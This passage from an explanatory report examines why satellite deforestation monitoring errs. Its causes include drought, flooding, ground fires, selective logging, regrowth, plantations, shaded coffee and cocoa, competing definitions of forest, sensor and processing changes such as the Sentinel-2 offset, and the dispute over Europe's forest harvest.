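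A system that compares each pixel with its own past handles ordinary leaf loss well but handles drought poorly. Suppose a dry forest's lowest September vegetation cover over three normal years was 45%, and a severe drought reduces it to 10%. The loss of 35 percentage points exceeds the 30-point minimum for DIST-ALERT on Global Forest Watch. After four anomalous images, the alert becomes high-confidence, even though all four show the same leafless trees. Repeated observation helps rule out passing cloud or haze, but it may not rule out leaf loss from drought, which can last for weeks.

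The same drought can hide real clearing later. DIST-ALERT's vegetation test compares current cover with the lowest value from the previous three years, which is now 10%. If someone clears the forest completely the following September, cover can fall only 10 points below that baseline, too little for the test to detect. The system's other test, which checks for unusual colours, might still detect the clearing, as might the vegetation test on an image from a greener month. Evergreen forest is less prone to both errors. If its cover drops from 85% to 70% in the drought, the loss stays below the threshold, and a later clearing still shows as a fall of up to 70 points.

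### Flooding

Flooding can make land look darker or brighter to radar, depending on whether trees stand in the water. Open water is smooth and deflects the pulse away from the satellite, so a flooded field or low swamp turns dark, much like newly cleared ground. Under trees, the pulse can bounce off the water, hit a trunk and return to the satellite. This "double bounce" makes flooded forest brighter. It is strongest at wavelengths of about 24 centimetres, which are long enough to pass through the leaves. Sentinel-1 uses waves of about 5.6 centimetres, most of which scatter in the upper canopy, so the effect in its images is weaker and depends on how open the forest is.

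Both changes can cause errors. If a system builds its baseline in the flood season, the signal drops when the water recedes, and the system may report tree loss where only the water has gone. If a flood covers a new clearing full of stumps and trunks, double bounce can keep the signal high and delay the alert. Engineers measure these changes in decibels, with a change in power from *P<sub>1</sub>* to *P<sub>2</sub>* equal to

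$$\Delta = 10 \log_{10}\left(\frac{P_2}{P_1}\right)$$

A fall of 3 decibels means the returned power has halved. If clearing lowers the signal by 3 decibels and flooding the debris raises it by 2, the signal falls by only 1 decibel overall, a change that speckle alone can produce.

Masking permanent rivers and lakes does not solve the problem on Amazon floodplains, because the shoreline moves with the seasons. The wetland study from the eastern United States described earlier tracked flooding alongside vegetation for this reason. Analysts also need to account for flooding in optical images, because water absorbs near-infrared light, so a flood lowers NDVI even when no trees die.

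### Fire under a standing canopy

Fires in humid forest often spread along the ground, burning litter and seedlings without burning the crowns. A satellite may detect heat or smoke on the day of the fire but little change in the canopy. Heat-damaged leaves turn brown and fall over the following weeks, and many of the injured trees die over the following years. An image taken soon after the fire therefore cannot show whether the area will remain forest.

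Analysts often measure burns with the normalised burn ratio, which replaces the red band in NDVI with short-wave infrared:

$$NBR = \frac{NIR - SWIR}{NIR + SWIR}$$

As an illustration, intact forest with reflectances of 0.40 in NIR and 0.10 in SWIR has a ratio of 0.60. Scorched but standing forest (0.30 and 0.15) has a ratio of 0.33, and a felled and burned plot (0.15 and 0.20) has a ratio of −0.14. A model that classifies every ratio below 0.40 as clearing will mark the scorched forest as cleared. The ratios of scorched forest and cleared land can be closer than in this example if the ground fire is severe or the clearing is only partly burned.

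Charcoal and earlier fire damage also hide clearing. Konishi and Pedrini's networks tended to miss burned plots, as the previous section described. A related error occurs when people cut down forest that burned the year before. The earlier image already shows brown or missing leaves, so the two images differ less than they would for intact forest.

Later images help because burned forest usually turns green again, while pasture or crops take over cleared land. Young pasture also turns green, so the analyst has to look at structure or texture as well as colour. In *GFC2020*, the paper behind the European Commission's map of the world's forests in 2020, Bourgoin, Verhegghen and colleagues (2026) acknowledge this difficulty for fires and logging close to that year. They argue that mapmakers need images from both before and after 2020 to establish what became of the land. An agency that has to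 send inspectors within days cannot wait for later images.

### The Amazon in 2023 and 2024

Severe drought combines these problems over a very large area. The Rio Negro at Manaus fell to record lows in October 2023 and October 2024, and fires spread through forest that is normally too wet to burn. In such a year, a model can lose much of its precision even if it recognises clearing as well as before. For example, if people clear 5,000 hectares in a million hectares of forest, a model with 80% recall finds 4,000 of them. In a normal year it also wrongly marks 0.1% of the standing forest, about 1,000 hectares, so its precision is 80%. In a fire year, another 30,000 hectares burn without being converted, and the model marks a fifth of them as cleared. These 6,000 hectares of false detections reduce its precision to 36%.

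Fire involves all three parts of distribution shift. The images change because standing forest turns brown. The rate of clearing may also change, since fires escape from farms or landholders take advantage of damaged forest. The right label becomes uncertain because scorched canopy may recover or collapse. The networks compared in the previous section were trained on images taken between 2016 and 2019, so their scores are weak evidence of how they would perform in 2024.

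The yearly totals published since then depend heavily on how fire is treated. Global Forest Watch, using the University of Maryland's map of tree cover loss, reported about 2.8 million hectares of primary forest loss in Brazil in 2024 and attributed about two-thirds of it to fire. PRODES recorded about 630,000 hectares of clearing in the Amazon in the year to July 2024, roughly 30% less than the year before. These figures cover different areas and periods, and the worst of the 2024 fires came after July. But the PRODES estimate for the following year, which included those months, was even lower, at about 580,000 hectares. The main difference in what they measure is that the Maryland map counts the loss of tree canopy from any cause, while PRODES counts an area only once its primary forest is completely gone.

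Some burned forest was not counted as cleared until months after the fire. In May 2025, DETER's clearing alerts in the Amazon covered about 960 square kilometres, nearly twice as much as in May 2024, and Brazil's environment ministry attributed about half of that area to fire-damaged forest. INPE's definition of deforestation includes the final stage of gradual degradation, so the alerts for burned forest were not false detections under its rules. But an official who took them to mean that trees were felled in May 2025 would have been wrong about the cause and probably about the date.

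### Selective logging and gradual degradation

Selective loggers take a few valuable trees per hectare and leave the rest. If felling one tree opens a gap of 200 square metres, the gap fills two Sentinel-2 pixels but only 22% of a Landsat pixel. With the forest and soil reflectances used earlier, the mixed Landsat pixel has an NDVI of about 0.70, compared with 0.86 for intact forest and 0.20 for bare soil. A sensitive test may flag that drop. For example, a test that allows a drop of three times an RMSE of 0.04 would flag anything below 0.74. But a model trained to find completely cleared land would probably not flag it. New leaves can also close the gap within a few months.

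A threshold low enough to catch the first stages of a clearing also mislabels logging as deforestation. In the Ethiopian study described earlier, the analysts used the size of the break to separate degradation from deforestation. That works for one large event, but less well when someone thins a forest by 15% a year. No single year's change looks like clearing, yet after five years more than half of the canopy is gone. PRODES records the whole polygon as deforested in the year the last trees fall.

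Radar is better at detecting missing trunks and crowns because it responds to structure, but speckle makes a gap of one or two pixels hard to detect. Analysts also rarely have records of where foresters thinned, pruned or harvested, and Ouaknine and colleagues count this lack of records as a source of uncertainty in forest maps in general.

### Regrowth on old clearings

Abandoned land in the humid tropics can turn green within a year and have a closed canopy of young trees a few years later. If clouds hide the land while the soil is bare, the next clear image may show dense green vegetation, causing the monitoring system to miss the clearing. Radar can distinguish regrowth from the original forest for longer because the new stems are thinner and shorter, although its signal also recovers as the trees grow.

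When somebody fells the regrowth, the sensor again records trees turning to soil, but whether this counts as a new loss depends on how the system treats pixels that were cleared before. PRODES leaves out the second clearing because its mask is permanent, and the Maryland loss map records only a pixel's first loss. The tropical moist forest map from the Joint Research Centre (JRC), the European Commission's scientific service, can record degradation, clearing and regrowth more than once in the same pixel.

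Farmers who practise shifting cultivation are most affected by this confusion, because they clear a plot, farm it, leave it fallow under young trees and later return. The Commission's 2020 map excludes moist tropical regrowth younger than five years, but no suitable global data exist for setting a similar age limit elsewhere. Bourgoin and colleagues compared the map with newer data on the causes of tree loss and found that about 42% of the area cleared by small- and medium-scale farming between 2001 and 2020 was mapped as forest. Some of it may have returned to forest. The rest was fallow, and if a farmer cleared it again in 2022, a comparison with the map would show deforestation.

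### Disputes over what counts as forest

Many of these errors are partly disagreements about definitions. The European Union's deforestation regulation, which applies to imports of cattle, cocoa, coffee, palm oil, rubber, soya and wood, defines forest as land of more than half a hectare with trees taller than five metres and canopy cover above 10%, or trees able to reach those thresholds. The definition excludes land that is mainly agricultural or urban. Satellites can estimate tree height and canopy cover, but often can't be used to determine whether land is agricultural or whether saplings will reach the thresholds.

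van Noordwijk, Dewi and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond imperfect maps*, point out that the regulation also limits deforestation to conversion to agricultural use. PRODES counts the complete loss of primary forest whatever follows. The two rules therefore give different answers for the same piece of land:

| What happened in 2024 | PRODES | EU regulation |
|---|---|---|
| Miners cleared old Amazon forest | Deforestation | Not deforestation, because the new use is not agricultural |
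| A rancher turned 25-year-old regrowth into pasture | Not new deforestation, because the old clearing is in the mask | Deforestation, if the regrowth was forest in 2020 |
| A farmer planted cocoa under a forest canopy | Not deforestation while the canopy remains | Deforestation, once the land is mainly agricultural |
| A company harvested and replanted eucalyptus | Not deforestation | Not deforestation |

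The boundary between forest and farmland can be arbitrary. The United Nations Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) counts rubber plantations as forest because the trees also provide timber, while the EU counts them as farmland.

A widely reported comparison of global maps shows the effect of such choices. Castle, Newton and colleagues (2026), in *Global forest dataset incongruence creates high uncertainties*, overlaid the eight most widely used datasets of forest cover. They divided the area that every map labels as forest by the area that at least one map labels as forest:

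$$agreement = \frac{area\ labelled\ forest\ by\ all\ eight}{area\ labelled\ forest\ by\ at\ least\ one}$$

At least one map showed forest on 6.8 billion hectares, and all the maps showed it on 26% of that area, or about 1.8 billion hectares. In its press release, the University of Notre Dame, where one of the researchers works, said the maps agreed only 26% of the time. Full agreement is a much stricter measure than accuracy, so this does not mean the maps had a 74% error rate. If eight maps of the same forest each left out a different 5%, every map would be 95% complete, but all eight would agree on only 60% of the forest. The 26% figure also excludes land that no map shows as forest.

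The map from the MODIS satellite sensors, which has 500-metre pixels and a narrow definition of forest, disagreed most with the others, and leaving it out raised agreement to 35%. Pixel size in general mattered little. Converting all eight maps to the same 500-metre grid raised agreement only from 26% to 27%. When Castle and colleagues grouped the converted maps by definition, agreement reached 47% among the six that include sparse forest and 42% among the four limited to dense forest. They conclude that definitions matter more than resolution. That is probably right, but part of the increase comes from comparing fewer maps, since removing a map can never lower agreement by this measure.

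Agreement was 50% in moist tropical broadleaf forest and 12% in dry tropical broadleaf forest. So the maps are least reliable as a baseline in dry forests, where leaf loss and drought also interfere most with change detection. Estimates of how many poor people live in or near forest in India ranged from 23 million to 252 million, depending on the map.

The study's comparison of two forest-loss maps is less well known but more relevant to an enforcement agency. Within the range of an endangered monkey in Pará and Mato Grosso, the Maryland and JRC maps agreed on only 37% of the area deforested between 2016 and 2021, although they agreed on close to 50% for 2021 alone. Both maps covered moist forest at 30-metre resolution in this comparison. Part of the disagreement must come from how each map handles repeated clearing and degradation. Castle and colleagues did not test which map was more accurate.

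### Timber plantations and a wrong baseline

Harvesting a plantation produces one of the clearest signals that a satellite can record, as tall trees turn to bare soil within days. It becomes a false detection when the baseline map labels the planted trees as natural forest. Suppose that a company planted 10,000 hectares of eucalyptus on old pasture in 2015 and harvests each stand every seven years. In five years it cuts about 71% of the estate. If the baseline map shows 20% of the estate as natural forest, then

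$$10{,}000 \times 0.20 \times 0.71 \approx 1{,}400\ hectares$$

will appear as deforestation, although nobody has cleared any natural forest. A second alert system cannot correct the mistake. It will confirm that trees fell, which is true, and the error lies in what the earlier map called them.

The EU's definition, by contrast, counts timber plantations as forest. A correct two-class map labels the whole estate as forest, so a simple overlay shows forest followed by tree loss on all 7,100 harvested hectares. To recognise a lawful harvest, an analyst has to know that trees will grow on the land again. The Commission's map tries to record these temporary gaps and includes 25 million hectares of "unstocked" forest, where harvest or fire has removed the trees. According to Bourgoin and colleagues, very young regrowth and recent clear-cuts may still appear as non-forest where forestry data are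 unavailable. Such errors could hide a later conversion to farmland.

The rules for wood also require distinguishing natural from planted forest, so the JRC made a separate map of forest types. NCASI, a research body of the American forest industry, complained in *Accuracy Assessment of the Preliminary Global Forest* (2025) that the Commission had published no accuracy figures for the preliminary version. NCASI and the US Forest Service set out to test the map against field plots from the national forest inventory, which is a stronger check than interpreting more satellite images.

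Replanting of tree crops can also be mistaken for deforestation. *Tree crop mapping of South America reveals links to deforestation and conservation* (Jiang, Raichuk and colleagues, 2026) maps orchards, oil palm, coffee and similar crops at 10-metre resolution. The Maryland map shows tree loss between 2000 and 2020 on about 23% of this tree-crop area. The researchers checked a random sample of that overlap against old high-resolution images. Forest had given way to tree crops in 36% of cases, but in 35% the farmer had only replanted or managed an existing plantation, usually a small one.

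### Shade-grown coffee and cocoa

Coffee and cocoa often grow beneath taller trees, which are most of what a satellite sees. *Is sub-metre resolution necessary for cocoa mapping?* (2026), a study from Côte d'Ivoire, notes that a dense upper canopy can hide the cocoa partly or completely. Bourgoin and colleagues say that such farms are easy to mistake for degraded forest in optical images, especially when tree cover exceeds 50%. If the baseline map labels the farm as forest and the farmer later removes some shade trees or replaces old coffee bushes, the loss looks like new deforestation. The opposite error occurs when a farmer clears only the undergrowth of a real forest and plants cocoa there. The canopy barely changes, so the system misses the conversion.

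Such farms are common in Ethiopia. According to the Ethiopian Coffee and Tea Authority's *A guide to the Ethiopian coffee value chain* (2026), the country's coffee grows in permanent shade systems on millions of parcels, typically smaller than half a hectare. The authority says that tree cover in coffee areas generally reflects farming from before 2020. It has an interest in keeping the country's exports acceptable to European buyers, but it is preparing national coffee maps for 2020 and 2024, which would let others test the claim.

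To exclude tree crops and other non-forest land from its 2020 map, the Commission combined several datasets to find all land that might be forest, then subtracted places that other datasets identify as cropland, plantations, towns or trees that are too short. This removed 578 million hectares of tree cover, of which agroforestry, the mixture of crops and trees, accounts for only 2.45 million, or 0.4%. That share is small partly because the method detects agroforestry from past tree loss or disturbance in places where agroforestry is likely, and an old shaded farm may show little of either if few trees have been felled there since the satellite record began.

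### Accuracy checks of the Commission's 2020 map

The map's makers tested version 2 against 21,612 points that experts had labelled from high-resolution images. About 18% of the land mapped as forest was not forest, and the map missed about 8% of real forest. The share of mapped forest that was not forest was highest in Africa, at 24.6%. The experts also recorded how the land at each point was used. The map showed forest at about 20% of the points where trees were in agricultural use, including a cluster of errors in Cameroon, and at 28% of the points on sparse or low woodland, many of them in Brazil's Cerrado and Caatinga.

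Van Noordwijk and colleagues argue that a coffee buyer, who already knows the land is a farm today, needs the probability that a farm already there in 2020 appears on the map as forest. That probability can be very different from the 18% figure, which is the share of mapped forest that is wrong. Suppose a region has a million hectares of mapped forest, of which 180,000 are wrong, and 100,000 of those are shaded coffee. If the region has 150,000 hectares of shaded coffee altogether, the map is wrong for two-thirds of it.

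They report a figure of two-thirds from a study of agroforestry plots in Indonesia. Less complete accounts describe similar results from coffee areas in Latin America. Mongabay's *Researchers find concerning gaps in global maps used for EUDR compliance* (2025) describes early work by Melvin Lippe, of Germany's Thünen Institute, and colleagues in Mexico. *Faulty Maps May Hurt Farmers*, in the coffee trade magazine Fresh Cup, cites research by the Alliance of Bioversity International and CIAT, an agricultural research organisation.

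| Source | What the check covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Bourgoin and colleagues | Trees in agricultural use, worldwide | About 20% of points mapped as forest (version 2) |
| Jiang and colleagues | Reference points, South America | 10% misclassified in version 2, 43% in version 1 |
| van Noordwijk and colleagues | Coffee, cocoa and rubber agroforestry, Indonesia | About two-thirds mapped as forest |
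| Fresh Cup | Coffee areas in Colombia, China, Guatemala and Mexico | More than half mapped as forest |
| Mongabay | 600 coffee plots in Mexico | Available maps wrongly flagged about three-quarters |

The Mexican result concerns the available global maps in general, and Lippe described it as preliminary. According to its own *New mapping system ends farm mislabeling, protecting coffee and cacao trade*, the Alliance is looking for investors in reference data meant to correct such errors, so it benefits if people think the existing maps are poor. Even so, the researchers found results of similar size for shaded crops in different countries.

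Jiang and colleagues' 10% covers all tree crops, including large oil palm estates that the map usually gets right, so it does not necessarily contradict the other findings. Version 2 reduced the area of tree crops shown as forest by 53% in Brazil but only 12% in Colombia, where many small coffee plots still appear as forest. Even as an average, 10% may be too low, because the same study found that version 2 labels as forest 3.27 million hectares of the tree crops that the study mapped, roughly a third of the total. The new tree-crop map is wrong for about 17% of the land that it marks, which can explain some of the gap between the two figures but hardly all of it.

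The makers' own comparison with crop maps calls for similar caution. In it, version 2 labels as forest 6% of the land that is very probably cocoa in Côte d'Ivoire and Ghana, 7% of probable oil palm and 31% of probable rubber. The test used only pixels that a crop model had given at least a 90% probability of being the crop, and these are likely to be the farms where the crop is easiest to see. The overlap with forest grew when the makers lowered the threshold to 70%.

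Small error rates also accumulate. If a shipment contains coffee from ten plots and the map has a 15% chance of being wrong for each, the chance of at least one error is

$$1 - 0.85^{10} = 0.80$$

This calculation, from van Noordwijk and colleagues, assumes that errors are independent. But errors cluster where farms resemble each other, so one cooperative may have no trouble while another has nearly all its members' plots wrongly mapped as forest.

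The JRC does not present the map as proof. Bourgoin and colleagues consider missed forest the more serious error, because more detailed local data should later show which farms the map wrongly labels as forest. They recommend adding national or regional maps, and suggest ground samples or geotagged photographs. The regulation does not require any particular map. According to Mongabay, a review of 21 global maps by Lippe's group found only two that met all of the regulation's criteria. For cocoa, ConfectioneryNews' *Ghana and Côte d'Ivoire's cocoa maps more accurate than global datasets* (2025) reports that a study by the World Cocoa Foundation, an industry body, favoured the two countries' national maps.

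The JRC has since released version 3, dated November 2025. *Methodology, Accuracy Assessment and Comparison* (Bourgoin, Verhegghen and colleagues, 2026) reports better accuracy than for version 2 and a very good match with the FAO's estimate of the world's forest area, which version 2 had exceeded by 9.5%. This improvement in the global total is weaker evidence of accuracy on any one farm, because coffee plots wrongly mapped as forest in Colombia and dry woodland wrongly left out in Tanzania can cancel each other in the sum.

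## Changes in satellites, cloud cover and image processing

A model's input data can also change even when the forest does not. An agency may switch to a new satellite, lose an old one, or receive the same images processed with new software. Each of these changes *p(x)*, the distribution of the images. Unlike a drought or a fire, they can affect every pixel in a country from one day to the next.

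### New sensors and new corrections

Different satellites seldom record the same values for the same forest. Landsat 7's near-infrared band covers wavelengths from 0.77 to 0.90 micrometres, while Landsat 8's covers only 0.85 to 0.88. Sentinel-2 has a wide near-infrared band with 10-metre pixels and a narrow one with 20-metre pixels, so the values also depend on which band the analyst uses. If a new sensor records a forest's red reflectance as 0.04 instead of 0.03, and near-infrared reflectance stays at 0.40, NDVI falls from 0.86 to 0.82. A test that flags drops of 0.12 would not flag this change, but a further drop of only 0.08 would then trigger it.

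Pixel size especially affects neural networks, because they learn shapes as well as colours. The networks in the three-site Brazilian experiment took squares of 64 by 64 Landsat pixels as input, about 1.9 km on a side. With Sentinel-2's 10-metre pixels, a 64 by 64 square is only 640 metres on a side. A clearing ten pixels wide in Landsat is thirty pixels wide in Sentinel-2, and a new road a kilometre away falls outside the smaller square.

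Atmospheric correction can shift the values too. Haze scatters extra sunlight into the sensor, mostly at shorter wavelengths, and correction software estimates how much to subtract. If haze adds 0.03 to red and 0.01 to near infrared, uncorrected forest has an NDVI of 0.74 instead of 0.86. According to the European Space Agency's guide *Level 2A Algorithms and Products*, corrected Sentinel-2 images became a standard product for Europe in March 2018 and for the whole world that December. Analysts can correct earlier images themselves, but if they use a different program, their series may have a break in 2018 even where the forest didn't change.

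### The offset in Sentinel-2 images

On 25 January 2022, ESA began adding 1,000 to the pixel values of Sentinel-2 images. ESA stores reflectance as whole numbers, with 10,000 standing for a reflectance of 1, so a reflectance of 0.03 had until then appeared as 300. Correction can produce slightly negative values over very dark surfaces, and the old format cut these off. A notice by the mission's technical manager on ESA's user forum, *Introduction of additional Radiometric Offset in PB04.00 products*, explains that the shift preserves this information. The user has to reverse it:

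$$reflectance = \frac{stored\ value + offset}{10{,}000}$$

ESA initially set the offset to −1,000 for all bands and records it in the data that accompany each image.

Suppose that an agency's software skips this step. Forest with a red value of 300 and a near-infrared value of 3,000 now arrives as 1,300 and 4,000:

$$NDVI_{before} = \frac{3000 - 300}{3000 + 300} = 0.82 \qquad NDVI_{after} = \frac{4000 - 1300}{4000 + 1300} = 0.51$$

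The difference between the bands is still 2,700, but their sum has grown from 3,300 to 5,300. The statistical test described earlier, which predicts 0.82 for a forest pixel and flags anything below 0.70, would flag all such forest in the first image after the change.

When both images in a pair contain the offset, a model can make the opposite error and miss a clearing. Bare soil with values of 2,000 and 3,000 has a true NDVI of 0.20, but the offset reduces it to 0.14. Clearing the forest then lowers NDVI by 0.37 instead of 0.62, so a model that flags drops above 0.40 doesn't detect it.

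Users in the forum thread described this problem. One had set an NDVI threshold for bare ground from fieldwork and got reasonable results from newer images only after subtracting 1,000 from the pixel values. Another, De Sancts, traced strangely low values to the same cause. A third pointed out that the formula in ESA's specification lacked its brackets. Without them, the formula turns 1,300 into 1,299.9 and leaves the error in place.

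Software can also remove the offset twice. In *Offset applying on Element84 products*, a question on the code-sharing site GitHub, a user asked whether a program was subtracting it from images that the supplier had already corrected. Forest would then have red and near-infrared values of −700 and 2,000, giving an impossible NDVI of 2.08 that would reveal the mistake. Bare soil would have a plausible NDVI of 0.33, so a rule that maps everything below 0.30 as bare would miss that soil.

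Copernicus Australasia's *Sentinel-2 product upgrade*, a notice from a regional data centre, warned users of a "high risk" to products made from the images. Sentinel Hub's *Sentinel-2 processing baseline changes and dnFormat* said that the image service would make the correction for its customers. The risk is greater for an agency that mixes images from several suppliers. ESA has also reprocessed older images with newer software, so the date of an image is not enough to tell whether it contains the offset.

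Whether a neural network fails depends on how engineers scale its input. Most subtract a mean and divide by a standard deviation. The extra 1,000 cancels out if they calculate the mean separately for each image. But if they reuse the mean from the training images, every pixel value is still 1,000 too high, which is two standard deviations if the standard deviation is 500.

### Cloud and cloud masks

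Optical satellites can detect a clearing only on a clear day. The two Sentinel-2 satellites together pass over a place about every five days. If one pass in five is clear, the average gap between clear views is 25 days, and a system that needs four of them for a high-confidence alert takes about 100 days. The chance that all twelve passes in two months are cloudy is

$$0.8^{12} = 0.07$$

If only one pass in twenty is clear, the chance rises to 54%. These figures treat the passes as independent, but cloudy passes come in runs, so long gaps are more common than the formula predicts. Longer gaps make it more likely that regrowth will hide the clearing before a satellite gets a clear view of it.

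Composites fill cloud gaps best when cloud cover is already low. A sixteen-day composite combines about three satellite passes. In a dry season with 70% of passes clear, a pixel has a 97% chance of at least one clear view. In a wet season with 20% clear, the chance is 49%, so about half the map would have no data.

Smoke delays detection in the same way, and can move loss from one year's total to the next. Global Forest Watch reports that tropical primary forest loss from fire fell by half in 2025 from the record level of 2024. But smoke hid some fires in November and December 2024, and their damage often entered the 2025 data, so the real fall may have been steeper.

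Replacing the cloud mask can create a false trend even if the weather stays the same. Suppose cloud covers 400,000 hectares of a forest and the mask misses 0.5% of it. A system that compares single images may mark those 2,000 hectares as cleared, along with 400 hectares of real clearing. A better mask that misses only 0.1% reduces the false detections to 400 hectares. The total falls from 2,400 hectares to 800, and an official who didn't know about the new mask would report a two-thirds drop in deforestation. Requiring several anomalous observations before marking an area as cleared removes most of these errors but delays detection.

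A mask can also discard too much. Freshly exposed soil is bright, like cloud, so a strict mask may hide the clearing the agency is looking for. In the forum thread, the technical manager noted that ESA's classification sometimes labels built-up land as cloud shadow.

### Failed satellites

When a satellite fails, the remaining images usually look normal, but there are fewer of them. If only one of the two Sentinel-2 satellites were working, a place where one pass in five is clear would have a 26% chance of no clear view in two months, compared with 7% when both are working.

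A gap in the Landsat series still affects Brazil's maps of cleared vegetation. Part of Landsat 7's scanning mechanism failed in 2003, leaving stripes without data across about a fifth of each image. Landsat 5 stopped regular imaging in late 2011, and Landsat 8 launched in February 2013. Almeida and colleagues report that because Landsat images were missing in 2012, INPE's 2013 map combines two years of clearing for four biomes (the Atlantic Forest, Caatinga, Pampa and Pantanal) and three years for non-forest vegetation in the Amazon. A polygon labelled 2013 may therefore show land cleared in 2011.

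The Cerrado series can mislead in a similar way. Until 2012, interpreters mapped the savanna every two years, and INPE deliberately assigned half of each two-year total to each year. The published series therefore contains pairs of identical values, which hide any change between the two years in a pair.

A power fault stopped Sentinel-1B, one of the two main radar satellites, on 23 December 2021. ESA declared its mission over in August 2022. Sentinel-1A worked alone for about three years, until ESA launched a replacement, Sentinel-1C, in December 2024.

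Published measurements of the effect on radar alerts are hard to find, but its size can be roughly estimated from the satellites' orbits. Each satellite repeats its path every twelve days, so a pair can cover the same ground every six. Suppose a system needs one anomalous pass to raise an alert and two more to confirm it. With two satellites, the first pass comes an average of three days after the clearing, and confirmation comes after fifteen days. With one satellite, these averages double to six and thirty days.

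The actual effect varied by area, because ESA had assigned many tropical areas to only one of the two satellites. Areas that only Sentinel-1A had covered kept their twelve-day interval, while those that had depended on Sentinel-1B got no new radar images until ESA changed Sentinel-1A's schedule.

### PRODES's move from Landsat to Sentinel-2

INPE changed the main source of images for PRODES while Sentinel-1A was still the only working Sentinel-1 satellite. Until 2023, interpreters mapped the Amazon forest and the Cerrado mainly from Landsat images. They began using Sentinel-2 images to fill cloudy areas in 2019 in the Amazon and in 2021 in the Cerrado. In 2024, Sentinel-2 became the main source for both, and interpreters used Sentinel-1 radar for the parts of the Amazon that stayed under cloud. The four smaller biomes had switched to Sentinel-2 a year earlier.

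The new images removed two old weaknesses of the Amazon map. INPE's *Estimativa de desmatamento na Amazônia Legal para 2025 é de 5.796 km2*, the technical note on the 2025 estimate, gives the figures:

| | Earlier years | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Span of image dates within one year's map | 171 days on average (2008–2024) | 48 days |
| Area that interpreters could not observe | 266,165 km² a year on average (2000–2024) | None in the priority areas |

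The span of dates matters because PRODES counts clearing between images, which may be more or less than a year apart. To get a yearly rate, INPE assumes clearing proceeds evenly. If two images are fourteen months apart and show 1,400 hectares of new clearing, the rate for twelve months is 1,200 hectares. INPE also estimates how much clearing was hidden by cloud. The latest figures need much less adjustment because the images were taken between 12 July and 28 August 2025, and on almost the same dates in 2024.

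INPE kept the 6.25-hectare minimum for the Amazon rate, which prevents thousands of newly visible small clearings from inflating the total. Interpreters may still draw the edges of larger clearings differently on the new images. A square clearing 245 metres wide measures 6.0 hectares and is not counted. If the interpreter places each edge five metres further out, it measures 6.5 hectares and is counted in full. Finer pixels could also reduce the mapped area by showing strips of surviving trees that the interpreter then leaves out.

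The best test would be to map one year from both satellites and compare the totals. Neither the Amazon note nor INPE's *A área de vegetação nativa suprimida no Bioma Cerrado*, its counterpart for the savanna, reports such a comparison. In the Amazon note, INPE recalculated the estimate 3,000 times, each time from a random 90% of the 282 priority map tiles. The mean was 5,801 km², close to the published 5,796 km², which shows that the total does not depend on a few tiles. But all the tiles come from the same satellites, so this test could not reveal a jump caused by changing satellites.

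The roughly 30% fall in Amazon clearing between 2023 and 2024 may therefore partly reflect the change of satellites. Redrawn edges are unlikely to explain a fall this large, but its exact size is uncertain. The further 11% fall in 2025 is more certain because the 2024 and 2025 figures rely on the same satellites and nearly the same dates.

The Cerrado series is more exposed to the change in satellites because its minimum clearing size is one hectare, which covers only 11 Landsat pixels but 25 of the 20-metre pixels that INPE now uses. A small clearing too faint to notice in a 2023 Landsat image could show up clearly in 2024 and enter the map a year late. INPE recorded 8,174 km² of cleared vegetation in the Cerrado in 2024 and 7,235 km² in 2025.

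### The dispute over Europe's forest harvest

In 2020, a change in a map's sensitivity led to a political argument. *Abrupt Increase in Forest Harvested Area over Europe After 2015*, by Ceccherini, Duveiller and colleagues, reported that the area harvested each year in 26 EU countries was 49% larger in 2016–2018 than in 2011–2015, and that the loss of biomass had grown by 69%. The researchers, who work at the European Commission's JRC, warned that continued harvesting at this rate could hamper the EU's climate plans.

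They took their data from Global Forest Change, the University of Maryland's map of tree cover loss. They removed losses from fires and major storms and treated the rest as harvest. Sweden and Finland accounted for more than half of the increase. They estimated that ageing forests could explain at most a tenth of it, so they pointed to growing demand for wood, possibly encouraged by EU policy on renewable energy. They acknowledged that the map might be biased, especially around 2011, but considered the result reliable because the jump came in 2016.

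Palahí, Valbuena and colleagues (2021), in *Concerns about reported harvests in European forests*, replied that the jump was largely an artefact. They wrote that the Maryland map had become more sensitive to forest loss since 2013, with a major improvement in 2015, and that the same data showed similar jumps in forests in Asia and North America. Peter Potapov, one of the 33 authors, helps to make the map.

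The arithmetic of their objection applies to any deforestation map. The area that a map marks depends on the area really cut and on both kinds of error:

$$marked\ area = real\ area \times \frac{recall}{precision}$$

If recall rises from 60% to 89% while precision stays the same, the area marked as harvested grows by about 49% even if the amount of felling does not change. Ceccherini and colleagues counted pixels on the map and checked a sample for false detections, but not for missed harvest. Palahí and colleagues added that a more sensitive method may detect older losses late and assign them to the wrong year. Such a method would also begin to detect thinning, which removes only some of the trees and accounts for two-thirds of the harvested area in Sweden and Finland.

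They also argued that many supposed harvests were insect damage in Spain and the Czech Republic or storm damage in Germany, Poland and Austria. Official statistics showed that Europe's timber harvest had grown by about 6%, which they attributed mostly to recovery from the recession.

In *Reply to Wernick, I. K. et al.; Palahí, M. et al* (2021), the original team of Ceccherini, Duveiller and colleagues conceded part of the argument. They examined 5,337 points in Sweden and Finland on detailed aerial and satellite images, and counted a point as harvested only if more than half the tree cover was gone. The table converts their published areas to yearly averages.

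| Sweden and Finland | 2011–2015 | 2016–2018 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss marked on the map, per year | 381,000 ha | 587,000 ha | +54% |
| Clear-cut area estimated from the sample, per year | 387,000 ha | 523,000 ha | +35% (± 16 points) |
| Precision of the map | 84.3% | 75.1% | |
| Recall of the map | 83.1% | 84.3% | |

The increase was thus about a third smaller when estimated from the sample. In the formula, this reduction comes from the ratio of recall to precision, which rose from 0.99 to 1.12, almost entirely because precision fell. The newer map marked more thinned forest, which counts as a false detection when measuring clear-cuts. The share of marked points that had lost less than half their trees rose from 16% to 25%.

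Ceccherini and colleagues argued that the remaining increase was real. Landsat 8 had been working since 2013, too early to explain a jump in 2016, and the number of cloud-free images had not changed significantly since then. Only 10 of the 26 countries showed a statistically significant increase, whereas the researchers would expect a more sensitive algorithm to raise the figures everywhere. Loss from forestry had grown by an average of 15% in Canada, China, Russia and the United States, compared with 59% in the EU on the same website. Large harvested patches, which even the older method should have found, had increased as much as small ones.

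They admitted that their method underestimated damage from storms and insects. It estimated that 6.3 million cubic metres of timber a year were salvaged from damaged forest in the earlier period and 31.7 million in the later one, while national reports gave 41.7 million and 66.6 million. They argued that the error had not affected the trend, because both sets of figures rose by about 25 million.

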